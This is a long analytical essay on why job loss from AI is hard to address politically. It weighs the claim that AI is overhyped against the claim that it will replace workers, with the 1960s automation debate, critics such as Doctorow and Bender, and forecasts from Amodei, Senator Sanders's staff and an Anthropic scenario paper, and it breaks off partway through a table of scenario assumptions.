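# Why job loss from AI is hard to discuss politically: the overhype claim, the replacement claim and the search for a common message

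## Two claims about AI and work

Artificial intelligence (AI) software now writes text and computer code, answers customers' questions and carries out office tasks that people used to do for pay. Whether many people will lose their jobs as a result has become a political question, and most of the public argument is between two claims. The overhype claim is that the industry has exaggerated AI's abilities or prospects and that the boom will fade. The replacement claim is that AI will eliminate paid work on a large scale within years.

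Voters who think AI is overhyped will ask who pays when share prices fall, and why the government should subsidise the data centres it runs on. Voters who expect AI to replace workers will ask how people are to live once nobody needs to hire them. A politician has to answer both groups, often in the same room, and a policy that makes sense under one claim can look foolish under the other. For example, a permanent income for displaced workers would make no sense if AI were a fad.

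Some people make both claims at once. Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and digital rights activist, wrote in *AI is how bosses wage war on "professions"* (2026), on his site Pluralistic, that AI cannot do your job but that "an AI salesman can convince your boss to fire you" and install the AI anyway. According to Futurism's *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse*, he told a worried student that the boom is a bubble, sustained by the false promise that AI can replace workers, and that it will burst and take the economy with it. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* similarly argues that the industry's course devalues people's crafts "whether or not the technology even works well".

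The claims that AI cannot do a job and that it threatens that job are compatible, though they can sound contradictory to a listener. A manager who dismisses staff acts on a belief about the software, and that belief may be wrong. The industry's advertising encourages that belief. Billboards in San Francisco urge employers to stop hiring humans, according to *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), an interview in the magazine Jacobin. Doctorow gives the example of a psychotherapist. One who uses AI to transcribe sessions has gained a tool, but one who has to supervise 20 chatbot "therapists", and step in when a chatbot says something dangerous to a patient, has a different and worse job. Some of that therapist's former colleagues have presumably lost their jobs.

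Doctorow's argument explains a wave of dismissals better than it explains a lasting loss of work, because a firm that replaces its staff with software that fails ought to lose customers and start hiring again. The argument also depends on the software staying bad. If AI can do the job after all, a warning about salesmen who oversell it doesn't help the workers it replaces.

### Four quantities that the debate runs together

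How capable AI is, how widely people use it, how much AI companies are worth and how many jobs disappear are separate questions, but people on both sides cite evidence about one as if it settled another.

To connect capability with jobs, economists estimate exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or affect. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss; the therapist with the transcription tool, for example, has an exposed job but keeps it.

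A technology can also exist for years before it is widely used. The researcher Frank Lynn examined 20 major innovations for the US National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in 1966. Even after the Second World War, when the process had sped up, commercial development began an average of nine years after a basic discovery, and the product reached the market five years later. The commission estimated that perhaps another five years passed before the effect on the economy became large. Steam and diesel locomotives ran side by side for at least 30 years. Twenty cases is a small sample, and software reaches customers faster than locomotives did, but a firm still has to reorganise its work around a new tool before the tool changes its payroll.

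AI companies can be overvalued even if their products are useful. A bubble exists when asset prices or investment exceed what later profits can justify. WorldCom, a telecommunications company, was a fraud that set off a boom in fibre-optic cable. Doctorow pointed out in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023) that the cable remained after the company collapsed, with some in use today and some still unused. AI software could likewise remain in use after a crash in AI shares, so a crash would not necessarily bring back the old jobs.

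Displacement means that people lose jobs, or are not hired, because AI does the work. Lost hiring is easy to miss because no one is dismissed. Earlier machines show that displacement can be severe in one trade while national unemployment stays low. According to the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, American coal mining lost 46 per cent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954. Yet national unemployment averaged only about 3 per cent in 1953, at the end of the Korean War. Jobs can also disappear without a machine taking over the work, as when a stock-market crash brings on a recession and builders stop building.

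Job counts don't measure how national income is divided between workers and owners of capital. The part that goes to workers, called the labour share, can fall while employment holds steady if wages grow more slowly than output. People who still have their jobs may then have the same complaint as people who have lost theirs.

### The automation dispute of the 1960s

Americans had a version of this argument sixty years ago, during what the historian Andrew Meade McGee calls an "automation panic" in *Confronting Automation*. Unemployment rose from 5.0 per cent in June 1959 to 7.1 per cent in May 1961, and many labour experts put much of the blame on automation, according to a 1961 *Time* article excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist (2014). Office workers had reason to worry as well as factory workers. The economist Robert Heilbroner warned that machines now threatened the skills of sorting,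 filing, checking and calculating, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) recounts.

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the socialist writer Michael Harrington, the president of a meatpackers' union and a Detroit car worker. The memorandum described revolutions in weapons and human rights, but the signatories were most concerned about a third, which they called cybernation, the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

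The committee argued that an industrial economy distributes income through jobs, so people can consume because they have helped to produce. Cybernated machines could produce almost without limit and with hardly any workers. The people they replaced would fall back on unemployment insurance and welfare and could buy little, which would leave other workers without customers. The committee pointed to output per hour, which had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960, and to an official unemployment rate that had not dropped below 5.5 per cent in the decade. It estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official count.

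The committee believed the link between jobs and income was breaking, so it wanted government to replace the existing patchwork of benefits with a guarantee to every individual and family of "an adequate income as a matter of right". It did not want to stop the machines, but it would have let government use licences to regulate the pace of automation and limit the hardship. For the transition it listed nine measures, including public works at $2 billion or more a year, up to a million low-cost homes a year, and union bargaining on behalf of people who had already lost their jobs. The memorandum called promises of jobs "a cruel and dangerous hoax" on the workers most at risk, yet it also estimated how many jobs the public works would create. Two signatories, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, objected in a footnote that machines would take those jobs too.

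A White House lawyer replied in April, promising "thoughtful consideration" and mentioning that the president had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change. Congress created the commission that August. Its fourteen members included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, Thomas Watson of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. They reported in February 1966.

The commission rejected the view that a "glut of productivity" was about to make paid employment obsolete, and it rejected complacency as well. Its main move was to keep the general level of unemployment apart from the displacement of particular workers. For the general level it relied on a piece of accounting. Unemployment falls only when

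growth of output > growth of the labour force + growth of output per hour − yearly rate of decline in hours worked.

Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by 2.4 per cent a year, too slowly to employ a growing workforce that also produced more per hour. After 1960 it grew by slightly more than 4.5 per cent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 per cent by the end of 1965, while technology kept advancing. The commission therefore wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". New machines partly determine which people lose their jobs, but total demand for goods and services determines how many of them stay unemployed and for how long.

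The commission therefore recommended taxing and spending to keep demand high. It wanted the government to be the employer of last resort for people whom employers still passed over, beginning with about 500,000 public service jobs at a cost of perhaps $2 billion. It also wanted a minimum income for families who could not earn enough, and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the tax authority pays households below a set income instead of taxing them. Its other proposals included 14 years of free public education and a national computer system to match people with vacancies.

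The committee thought jobs were ending and the commission disagreed, but both proposed public employment and a guaranteed minimum income. The committee offered the income to everyone as a right, while the commission expected nearly all adults to earn their living and intended the minimum for those who could not.

The commission was right about the 1960s. In 1965, the year unemployment fell below 5 per cent for the first time since 1957, an essay in The New York Review of Books had already noted that the Triple Revolution "school" took high unemployment as visible proof of its case. The rate was 3.8 per cent when the commission reported. But Congress had asked the commission to look only ten years ahead, and it did not attempt to look further.

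The economist Wassily Leontief pointed to this gap when he reviewed the report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. The number of horses in the United States had risen until 1910, when it reached about 20 million. Leontief suggested that a commission of horses sitting in 1907 would have projected the trend forward, and that a few years later horses with the vote would probably have got tax cuts and more public spending. No amount of deficit spending would have stopped tractors from replacing them, but horses that owned stocks and bonds would have prospered. Leontief's point was that the labour share mattered in the end, meaning how income divides between hired workers and owners of capital. He thought that in a rich democracy this division depended more and more on votes. The fable shows that a long record of rising employment is weak evidence once a machine can do nearly everything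 the worker was hired for, though it does not show that people will be replaced as horses were.

Congress never created the permanent employer of last resort or the income guarantee that the two documents proposed, though the income guarantee came closer. Johnson appointed a second commission, on income maintenance, in January 1968, according to the Social Security Administration's *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968*. *Heineman Commission Proposal* describes the universal negative income tax that the commission proposed in its November 1969 report. By then, President Richard Nixon had announced a Family Assistance Plan worth $500 a year for each adult and $300 for each child. The political scientist Almaz Zelleke, in *Fifty Years Later, Reflecting on the Defeat of Nixon's Family Assistance Plan*, traces the plan in part to the second commission's work. Congress did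 not pass it. The debate had already shifted to poverty and the failings of welfare, and automation was largely absent from it.

### What a political message needs

Five members of the automation commission, including Reuther, added a comment to the 1966 report arguing that the problems were economically solvable and that the obstacles were "essentially political", above all a lack of urgency. The Ad Hoc Committee had also complained that the primary weakness of the retraining and depressed-area laws of its day was "not ineffectiveness but incoherence".

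A coherent political message needs a diagnosis of what is going wrong, a party to hold responsible, a remedy, and supporters who gain from the remedy. The remedy should address the cause given in the diagnosis, and the party blamed should be one that could have acted differently.

The 1964 memorandum proposed a remedy as bold as its diagnosis. It blamed few people besides members of Congress and the "budget-balancing economists" who encouraged them. The people who stood to gain most were, in the committee's word, "voiceless", so it wanted the unions to organise the unemployed. The commission traced unemployment to weak demand, and so to the government's past budgets. By the time it reported, the budgets had changed and most of the people who might have been angry about them had found work.

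Doctorow's message is stronger on blame. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), he describes investors who know how much the promise of a workplace without workers appeals to employers, and who need only sell that promise before it fails. He wants to burst the bubble as soon as possible because it grows more dangerous the longer it lasts, but he concedes that the aftermath will be "horrible". The workers whose support he needs would therefore be hurt by his remedy before they benefited from it, unless a government spent money during the crash, which Doctorow doubts the present politicians would do.

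## The case that AI is overhyped

People who call AI overhyped make at least four different arguments, often in the same text. Some say the software cannot understand or reason, so it cannot take over work that requires either. Some say AI companies will never earn enough to justify what they are spending. Others accept that AI works but expect organisations to take decades to absorb it. And some think that talk of replacement, whether or not it is true, draws attention away from the companies that hold power over workers. These arguments lead to different forecasts about jobs, and a person can accept one while rejecting the rest.

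### Whether the software understands anything

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast amount of human writing. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, argues that this training can never teach a model what words mean, because the text contains only form, while meaning connects words to things in the world. In 2021, she and three co-authors called the models "stochastic parrots", which became the popular name for this view. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Alex Hanna conclude that AI is a con, and that it will not replace your job but will make it a lot worse. The writer Dan Kagan-Kans quotes these claims to attack them in *The left is missing out on AI*, a February 2026 article in Transformer, a newsletter about AI.

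Bender also objects to the name of the technology. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) traces the term to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, where it served as one name for a mixed set of problems. The term now covers software for predicting protein shapes, playing chess, matching photographs and writing text. This matters for jobs because a success in protein science is no evidence that a chatbot can do a paralegal's work.

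Cory Doctorow used the argument to predict that a program that guesses probable words will make errors that look plausible. He made the prediction in a December 2025 speech at the University of Washington, published on Pluralistic as *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*. His example is software libraries, ready-made pieces of code that programmers call by name. Most libraries in a family have names that follow a pattern, but occasionally one does not, and the model guesses the usual form anyway. An attacker who expects this can publish a malicious library under the guessed name. A programmer checking the AI's work then has to spot a line that looks exactly like a correct one.

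Doctorow doubts that people can do this kind of checking all day. Airport screeners are good at spotting water bottles, which they see constantly, but bad at spotting the guns that government testers smuggle past them. He would be delighted if his hospital used AI as a second opinion, even if its radiologists then read 98 X-rays a day instead of 100. But he expects a salesman to tell the hospital to fire nine-tenths of its radiologists and have the rest approve the machine's diagnoses at great speed and take the blame for any that are wrong. On this view, jobs will disappear for as long as employers believe the salesman, and the jobs that remain will get worse.

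The strong form of the claim that word prediction cannot amount to skilled work does not fit what AI systems now do. By late 2026 they had proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even if they did so without understanding anything, we can no longer use that lack of understanding to judge which jobs are safe. Kagan-Kans quotes The Nation, a left-wing American magazine, which says AI knows things only in the way a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5. But calculating was once a paid occupation, which machines took over, and the office machines that worried Robert Heilbroner in the 1960s did filing without understanding it.

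Bender holds that a model trained on form alone cannot learn meaning "in principle". Kagan-Kans points out that no improvement in performance could then count against the claim, which makes it more a definition of meaning than a measurement of ability. He adds that "predicts the next word" now describes the training poorly, because developers also reward models for answers people prefer and train them to work through problems step by step.

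Gita Jackson argued in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited* that a sum done billions of times is still only a sum. Jackson also offered a test of performance, writing that a being that can reason should know that "strawberry" has three Rs, and that AI often gets this wrong. But a system that fails this test may still write working software, so the test is weak evidence about which work an employer can hand over to AI.

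The overhype claim still holds in a narrower form, as a complaint about errors. An AI system can catch many of its mistakes when it can run its own code or submit a proof to a checking program, but it has no such check when it advises a patient. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerated claims have pushed AI into war and health care before it is ready. That could be true even if AI takes over a good deal of programming.

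### Whether the investment can pay

A financial crash could put people out of work even if the software is excellent. Matthew Scherer makes this case in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, written for the LPE Project, a blog on law and political economy. He is a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly. Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, more and more of it borrowed. Many of the loans fall due within the next few years, so the borrowers need AI to earn money before then. Even a delay in the AI revolution could set off a crash, and there would be a worse one if the revolution never came.

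People who lost their jobs in such a crash might have worked in fields unrelated to AI, so retraining them to use it would not address the cause. Public spending to keep up demand, which the automation commission recommended in 1966, would suit this case better.

In his speech, Doctorow explains why companies would exaggerate. By his figures, investors pay $36 for each dollar Amazon earns and $10 for each dollar earned by Target, an established retailer, because they expect Amazon to keep growing. A company valued this highly can pay for staff and acquisitions with its own shares, but once growth stops, its share price falls to the level of an ordinary firm's. Facebook lost $240 billion in value in one day in early 2022 after reporting slightly slower American growth than it had expected. Executives whose companies already dominate their markets therefore need a new story about growth, and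 Doctorow sees AI as the successor to cryptocurrency and the metaverse. In Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI*, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, makes a similar point about start-ups, saying that venture capital's business model requires hype.

A motive to exaggerate can exist whether or not the product works, so it is not evidence either way. To settle whether it works, Scherer adds that language models produce plausible text whether or not it is true, and that AI has not measurably raised productivity. He cites a 2025 study in which programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up by about as much. The study tested tools that newer systems have since overtaken. His warning about a crash does not depend on this result, because the loans fall due whether or not it still holds.

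Capability matters somewhat to AI companies' finances, because better software should bring in more customers, but it doesn't guarantee profits. If several companies offer equally good models, competition may push prices so low that the firms using AI gain a great deal while the firms that built it cannot repay their debts.

Doctorow expects most of the big models to disappear after a crash, because nobody will find it worth paying to run the data centres. He fears that employers will then have neither the AI nor the workers they dismissed. He also expects the crash to leave behind cheap chips and free models that run on ordinary laptops. But these would make the next attempt at automation cheaper, so a crash might only postpone job losses. Kagan-Kans also thinks a crash is entirely possible, but that it probably would not stop AI development.

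### How fast organisations change

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had written the bestseller *AI Snake Oil*. They count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal, and they argue against picturing AI as something like a separate species. They also argue that a technology takes decades to spread through an economy after its invention, because people and organisations have to change the way they work.

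In the summer of 2025, some readers became more receptive to the idea that AI is a normal technology because OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, had disappointed them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told those readers that they had possibly misunderstood the thesis, which never depended on models being weak.

The difference is even clearer in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), in which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They sort opinion along two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between an invention and its effects. Chief executives who expect a century of progress within a few years take the power seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics. People who want to shield existing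 professions from AI take the bottlenecks seriously but ignore the power. The paper calls for more people to take both seriously.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well find new drugs faster, but a clinical trial will still take years. Unlike most people who make this point, they also ask whether drug testing can be made faster.

They also see a widening gap between tasks with a quick test of success and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers without hesitation. Much office work is also open-ended, since no quick test can show whether a manager has settled a dispute well or a planner has chosen the right site. Programming is easier to check, which is one reason to expect AI to affect programmers early.

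If the argument is right, AI will displace workers over many years, leaving schools, unions and legislatures time to respond. A quick change in how firms operate would count against the argument, but new proofs and better test scores from AI hardly do.

Even when change is slow across an economy, it can be fast in one trade, as it was in American coal mining after the war. An employer can also leave junior posts empty long before it reorganises anything. A new firm has no old routines to reorganise, so it can hire fewer people from the start.

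Kapoor and colleagues do not promise to protect jobs. They value slower change when it gives people time to shape the technology, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, and they give resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice as examples. A drivers' union or a bar association might see such measures as its best defence. A politician who quotes the "normal technology" thesis to reassure drivers or lawyers leaves out this objection.

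Some on the left reject the word "normal" in "normal technology". In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) treats it as a rhetorical move. The word can make a company's plans sound inevitable, though Narayanan and Kapoor chose it to take away some of AI's mystique.

### Who gains from talk of replacement

Matt Stoller, who writes a newsletter about monopolies, argues in his essay *Why Are We Pretending AI Is Going to Take All the Jobs?* that talk of replacement diverts attention from corporate power. Scherer makes a strategic version of this argument, saying that politicians who accept that a transformation is imminent can discuss only the policies that follow from that premise, which suits the industry.

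His main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of the technology companies. A report from Sanders's staff warned that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. The staff got this figure largely by asking ChatGPT to go through federal job descriptions and judge which occupations were most vulnerable. A chatbot's judgment of which jobs AI could replace is poor evidence for the estimate, which may turn out too high or too low.

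Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that people who protest against "AI" as if it were a single agent strengthen the hype and the companies behind it, because the term does not refer to any one thing. Doctorow suspects that even warnings about AI ending the world help sell it.

On this view, managers, owners and lawmakers determine the number of jobs, not the technology, so the remedies lie in law and bargaining. One remedy in Doctorow's speech is the US Copyright Office's refusal to grant copyright to works made by AI, which means a studio that wants to own its film has to pay people to make it. Another is to restore the right to bargain with every employer in an industry at once, which most American workers lost in the late 1940s. Hollywood's writers won their strike because they could bargain this way with the studios. Neither remedy depends on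 the software being bad, and the copyright rule would protect more jobs as the software improved, because without the rule studios would have more reason to replace writers.

Doctorow told the magazine Jacobin in 2026 that worrying about whether AI can do your job is unproductive, and that it matters more whom a machine works for. But the speech ends with a plan to burst the bubble by attacking, among other things, "the myth that AI can do your job". A campaign built on that line still has to convince people that AI can't do their jobs. Doctorow himself says that the point of radiology is to fight cancer, not to pay radiologists, and many patients would side with the hospital if they came to believe that the machine reads X-rays better than a radiologist.

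The complaint about diverted attention can be true even if the replacement claim is also true. If AI did most of the work, who owns it would matter more than it does today. This was Leontief's point about horses with shares. Some critics go further and argue that the alarm must be false because the industry benefits from it. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) objects to this habit on the left, where such alarm is called "criti-hype". People have reason to check a claim that a company profits from, but the profit doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

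### The quarrel on the left

Kagan-Kans argues that the left, as a movement, has refused to engage seriously with AI. He quotes four magazines, The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1, which all describe language models as devices that predict or rearrange text. He argues that if AI is fake, the only thing left to do is expose it, and even that may be unnecessary. N+1 wrote in the autumn of 2025 that the bubble would burst and that progress was already slowing and would stall. Within weeks, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had released much stronger models.

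Kagan-Kans exempts most elected politicians from this criticism. Sanders was already warning about AI, and Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman then running for Congress, said constituents came to him worried about what AI can do. None told him it was a fad. Kagan-Kans finds the intellectuals further behind on AI than the politicians, and behind conservative magazines too.

Kagan-Kans blames a split among researchers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at the University of Cambridge, told him that the people most optimistic about rapid progress have disproportionately gone into industry, partly because they need its computing power. Those who stay in universities are therefore more sceptical on average. Peer review also delays their work, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says academic papers appear a generation or two behind the best models. As a result, readers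 who trust universities and distrust companies hear mainly from sceptics. Kagan-Kans thinks the same split has made industry too optimistic.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on the impressions of the people he interviewed. He didn't count who moved or record what they believed beforehand. The explanation also leaves out money, which gives a researcher with shares in an AI company a reason to be optimistic regardless of temperament or computing power. A historian who commented on the article wrote that colleagues in the humanities worry less about whether the models work than about students who use them before learning to do the work themselves.

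The social sciences have a similar divide. Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, finds young technologists too optimistic about AI's benefits and mainstream economists prone to tunnel vision. Some economists have changed their views, including Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Nobel laureates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were prominent sceptics. Platformer reported that they signed a 2026 statement urging economists and policymakers to take the disruption seriously.

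Kagan-Kans compares dismissing AI to denying climate change. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to matter to anyone who doesn't know how the gas absorbs heat. He argues that "It only predicts the next word" makes AI sound just as unimportant and tells us just as little about the consequences. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman took up the comparison in June 2026 in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*. He accuses liberals, journalists and academics of denying the threat of AI as the right denied climate change, and begins with a 2023 article in which the linguist Noam Chomsky dismissed ChatGPT as pattern matching.

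A personal blog post, *I Think Rutger Bregman and the School for Moral Ambition Are Full of Shit*, answers that a vast body of research supports the case for climate change, while nothing comparable supports Bregman's vision of a 15-hour working week. The objection is sound for forecasts. No model of the labour market deserves as much trust as the physics of carbon dioxide, so doubting that AI will remove half of all office jobs does not mean denying an established finding. The comparison with climate denial fits better when somebody denies what the software can already do, because anyone can check that by giving it the task.

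Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers technology and labour, denied that the left was missing anything. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* he pointed to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, to local coalitions that had stopped data centres, and to public support for the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023. His case grew stronger in the midterm elections of November 2026, when all but one of 41 local ballot measures on data centres were decided against the data centres, by the count in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). He does not rely on the parrot argument, and said in a conversation at the Carnegie Endowment that AI is useful and that few people dispute its ability to write code.

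Merchant and Kagan-Kans are partly answering different questions. A movement can win votes against data centres because of electricity bills and still misjudge the AI that runs in them. The votes show that many Americans want to restrain the industry, but not that those voters have a plan for people who lose their jobs to AI.

The most useful reply came from Catherine Bracy, who leads TechEquity, a group that runs a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organisations in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she mostly sides with Kagan-Kans but considers the dispute about capability politically irrelevant, because AI is already changing society whether or not it is close to artificial general intelligence, meaning software that matches people at most mental work. She credits much of the left's success to the industry's bad behaviour. When the left takes AI seriously, it talks about "algorithmic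 bias" and corporate governance, while the right talks about children, relationships and the dignity of a job. The left also cannot describe what it wants AI to become if it has already called the technology unimportant.

By the autumn of 2026, Kagan-Kans's picture of the left was becoming outdated. The Nation, one of the four magazines he discussed, published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which called for fear and aggressive regulation. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) complained that scepticism had warped left-wing analysis. Villarreal argued that AI is on course for general intelligence and a new phase of class struggle, but also thinks there is a bubble.

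### Bad software and low wages

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer attacked the hype argument from another side in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* (2025). They share the left's hostility to the industry and agree that its marketing is full of falsehoods. But if hype is a false promise that a tool can do something, they argue, exposing it helps the investors and employers who might pay for the tool. Workers hear the promise as a threat, much like the warning in an anti-union meeting that anyone who asks for more is replaceable.

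The threat of replacement can lower wages before anyone has been replaced. If an employer has, or seems to have, a cheaper substitute for a skill, workers with that skill lose bargaining power, even if the substitute is worse. IKEA furniture often fails to survive a second move and fast fashion falls apart within months, but both took over large markets because they were cheap. Blix and Glimmer expect the same of AI services. Like Doctorow, they picture a therapist minding several chatbots at once. They also picture junior programmers earning unskilled pay after a few weeks of training in writing prompts. Each trade would have fewer decently paid jobs in the middle.

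They offer no wage data, so their argument rests largely on the furniture comparison. The comparison works best where customers can see the price and tolerate the defects, and less well for a hospital or an airline. Cheap therapy might also attract people who could never afford it before, so the number of therapists could stay steady while their pay fell.

The argument also shows a weakness in Doctorow's plan to unite workers with the public by showing that people will pay more for worse things. IKEA's customers pay much less for somewhat worse things, and most are content with that. Blix and Glimmer say they don't know which words would serve workers better than "hype", but they suggest a few, including "automated union busting".

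## The case that AI will replace workers on a large scale

AI will cause mass unemployment only if several things happen in turn. AI must be able to do tasks that people now do for pay. Employers must adopt it for those tasks, and it must replace their workers instead of helping them. Any rise in sales from lower prices must be too small to make firms hire people back. Finally, the people who lost their jobs must fail to find other work. Someone can believe everything the industry says about AI's abilities and still expect few job losses, because they think one of the later steps will fail.

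### From a task to a lost job

A job is a bundle of tasks, and AI rarely affects all of them equally. *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the example of a nurse. AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, and it may take over charting vital signs and ordering supplies. The hospital would still need nurses, but perhaps fewer of them. If software took over a third of the work on a ward with 30 nurses, the hospital could in principle divide the rest among 20.

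An employer will adopt AI for a task only if it costs less than the worker, including the cost of checking its output and of the mistakes that checkers miss. The employer may also have to reorganise the work around AI, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades.

Economists distinguish automation, where AI does the task, from augmentation, where it helps a person do it. Augmentation can also reduce employment, because a tool that doubles what each worker produces lets a firm employ half as many. The number of jobs then stays the same only if customers buy twice as much. They might well buy twice as much software if it were cheaper, but a company doesn't need more payroll processing when its clerks become faster.

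The replacement claim is strongest if AI also takes the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Someone who loses a job to AI needs to find other work that they are able to do and that still requires a person. Past machines usually left enough of that work, so the automation commission could say in 1966 that technology eliminates jobs and not work.

### Dario Amodei's warning

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). He based the figures on his own judgement rather than a model. He also considered it very possible that cancer would be cured and the economy would grow by 10 per cent a year while a fifth of people had no job.

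Anthropic's data showed that people were mainly using AI for augmentation at the time, but Amodei expected a shift to automation in "as little as a couple of years or less". Axios described a sequence in which companies first stop creating jobs, then stop filling vacancies, and finally replace existing staff. People looking for their first job would be affected first.

His two numbers are separate claims. Half of entry-level office jobs could disappear without unemployment reaching 10 per cent if young people found other work, so the unemployment figure also depends on them not finding it.

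Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why…*, recounts that Amodei has restated the warning several times. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace people at the lower skill levels first and then move up, and might leave a lasting underclass without work or on very low wages. In May he sounded more hopeful, saying that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, people will do the other 10 per cent, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. He was invoking the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. In June he wrote that large and lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for government support on the scale of a basic income.

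The May version differs from the others in both substance and tone. If AI does nine-tenths of a job and each worker produces ten times as much, employment holds up only if customers want about ten times as much and AI never learns the remaining tenth, which a general substitute for labour would learn.

Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June 2026, and Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. But Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so it could still come true.

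### The Sanders estimate of 97 million jobs

Unlike Amodei's warning, the figure of 97 million lost jobs in *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) has a method behind it. The paper is by the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labour and Pensions (HELP) Committee, who work for Senator Bernie Sanders, its senior minority member.

His staff took 15,638 tasks from 774 occupations in a federal database of job descriptions. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether, within ten years, technology could automate each task fully, partly, only with a human involved, or not at all. Technology included robots and other machines as well as chatbots. The staff combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplementary ones, and converted the score into a percentage of employees displaced. They multiplied that percentage by the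 number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results.

The estimated job losses were 40 per cent for registered nurses (1.3 million jobs), 89 per cent for fast-food and counter workers, 64 per cent for accountants, 54 per cent for software developers and 47 per cent for truck drivers.

The forecast therefore consists of 15,638 guesses by the chatbot about the next decade. Even better guesses would not have made the total reliable, because the staff converted task scores directly into a number of lost jobs. They made no allowance for hospitals that don't buy the technology, customers who buy more when prices fall, or nurses who spend the time they save with patients. The total measures exposure to AI, but the staff presented it as displacement. They had adapted the method from earlier work by OpenAI researchers, who concluded only that 46 per cent of jobs could have more than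 half of their tasks affected by future language models.

The staff admitted that "no one knows exactly what will happen", and called their result one potential future, in which corporations push ahead aggressively. Such caveats often get lost in news coverage. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) described the analysis as "ChatGPT-based" in the text, but its headline gave the rounded-up number without mentioning ChatGPT.

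The report also makes a better argument that does not rely on ChatGPT. The staff wrote that telling a factory worker who loses a job to learn to code is no use if AI takes the coding job as well. They also argued that AI could fill new jobs that would otherwise have gone to people.

Amodei's warning and the Senate estimate by Sanders's staff also concern different workers. Amodei's is about office workers, while the largest losses in the Senate estimate include fast-food workers, people who move freight by hand, shelf stackers and cashiers. AI could replace many of these workers only with the help of machines that lift and carry. A politician who cites the two forecasts as confirming each other is therefore combining a claim about software with one that is partly about robots.

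### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assign a number to every step from task to job loss. The working paper is from the Anthropic Institute, part of the same company as Amodei's warning. They describe three scenarios for the American economy at the start of 2030, which they call modest, substantial and extreme. They give no probabilities and say the scenarios are not predictions.

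They divide workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, in management, the professions, sales and offices, hold 62.4 per cent of jobs, and AI affects only their tasks. Everyone else, from cooks to electricians, does work that AI does not touch directly. The main assumptions for 2030 are these:

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
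| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | more than 100% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

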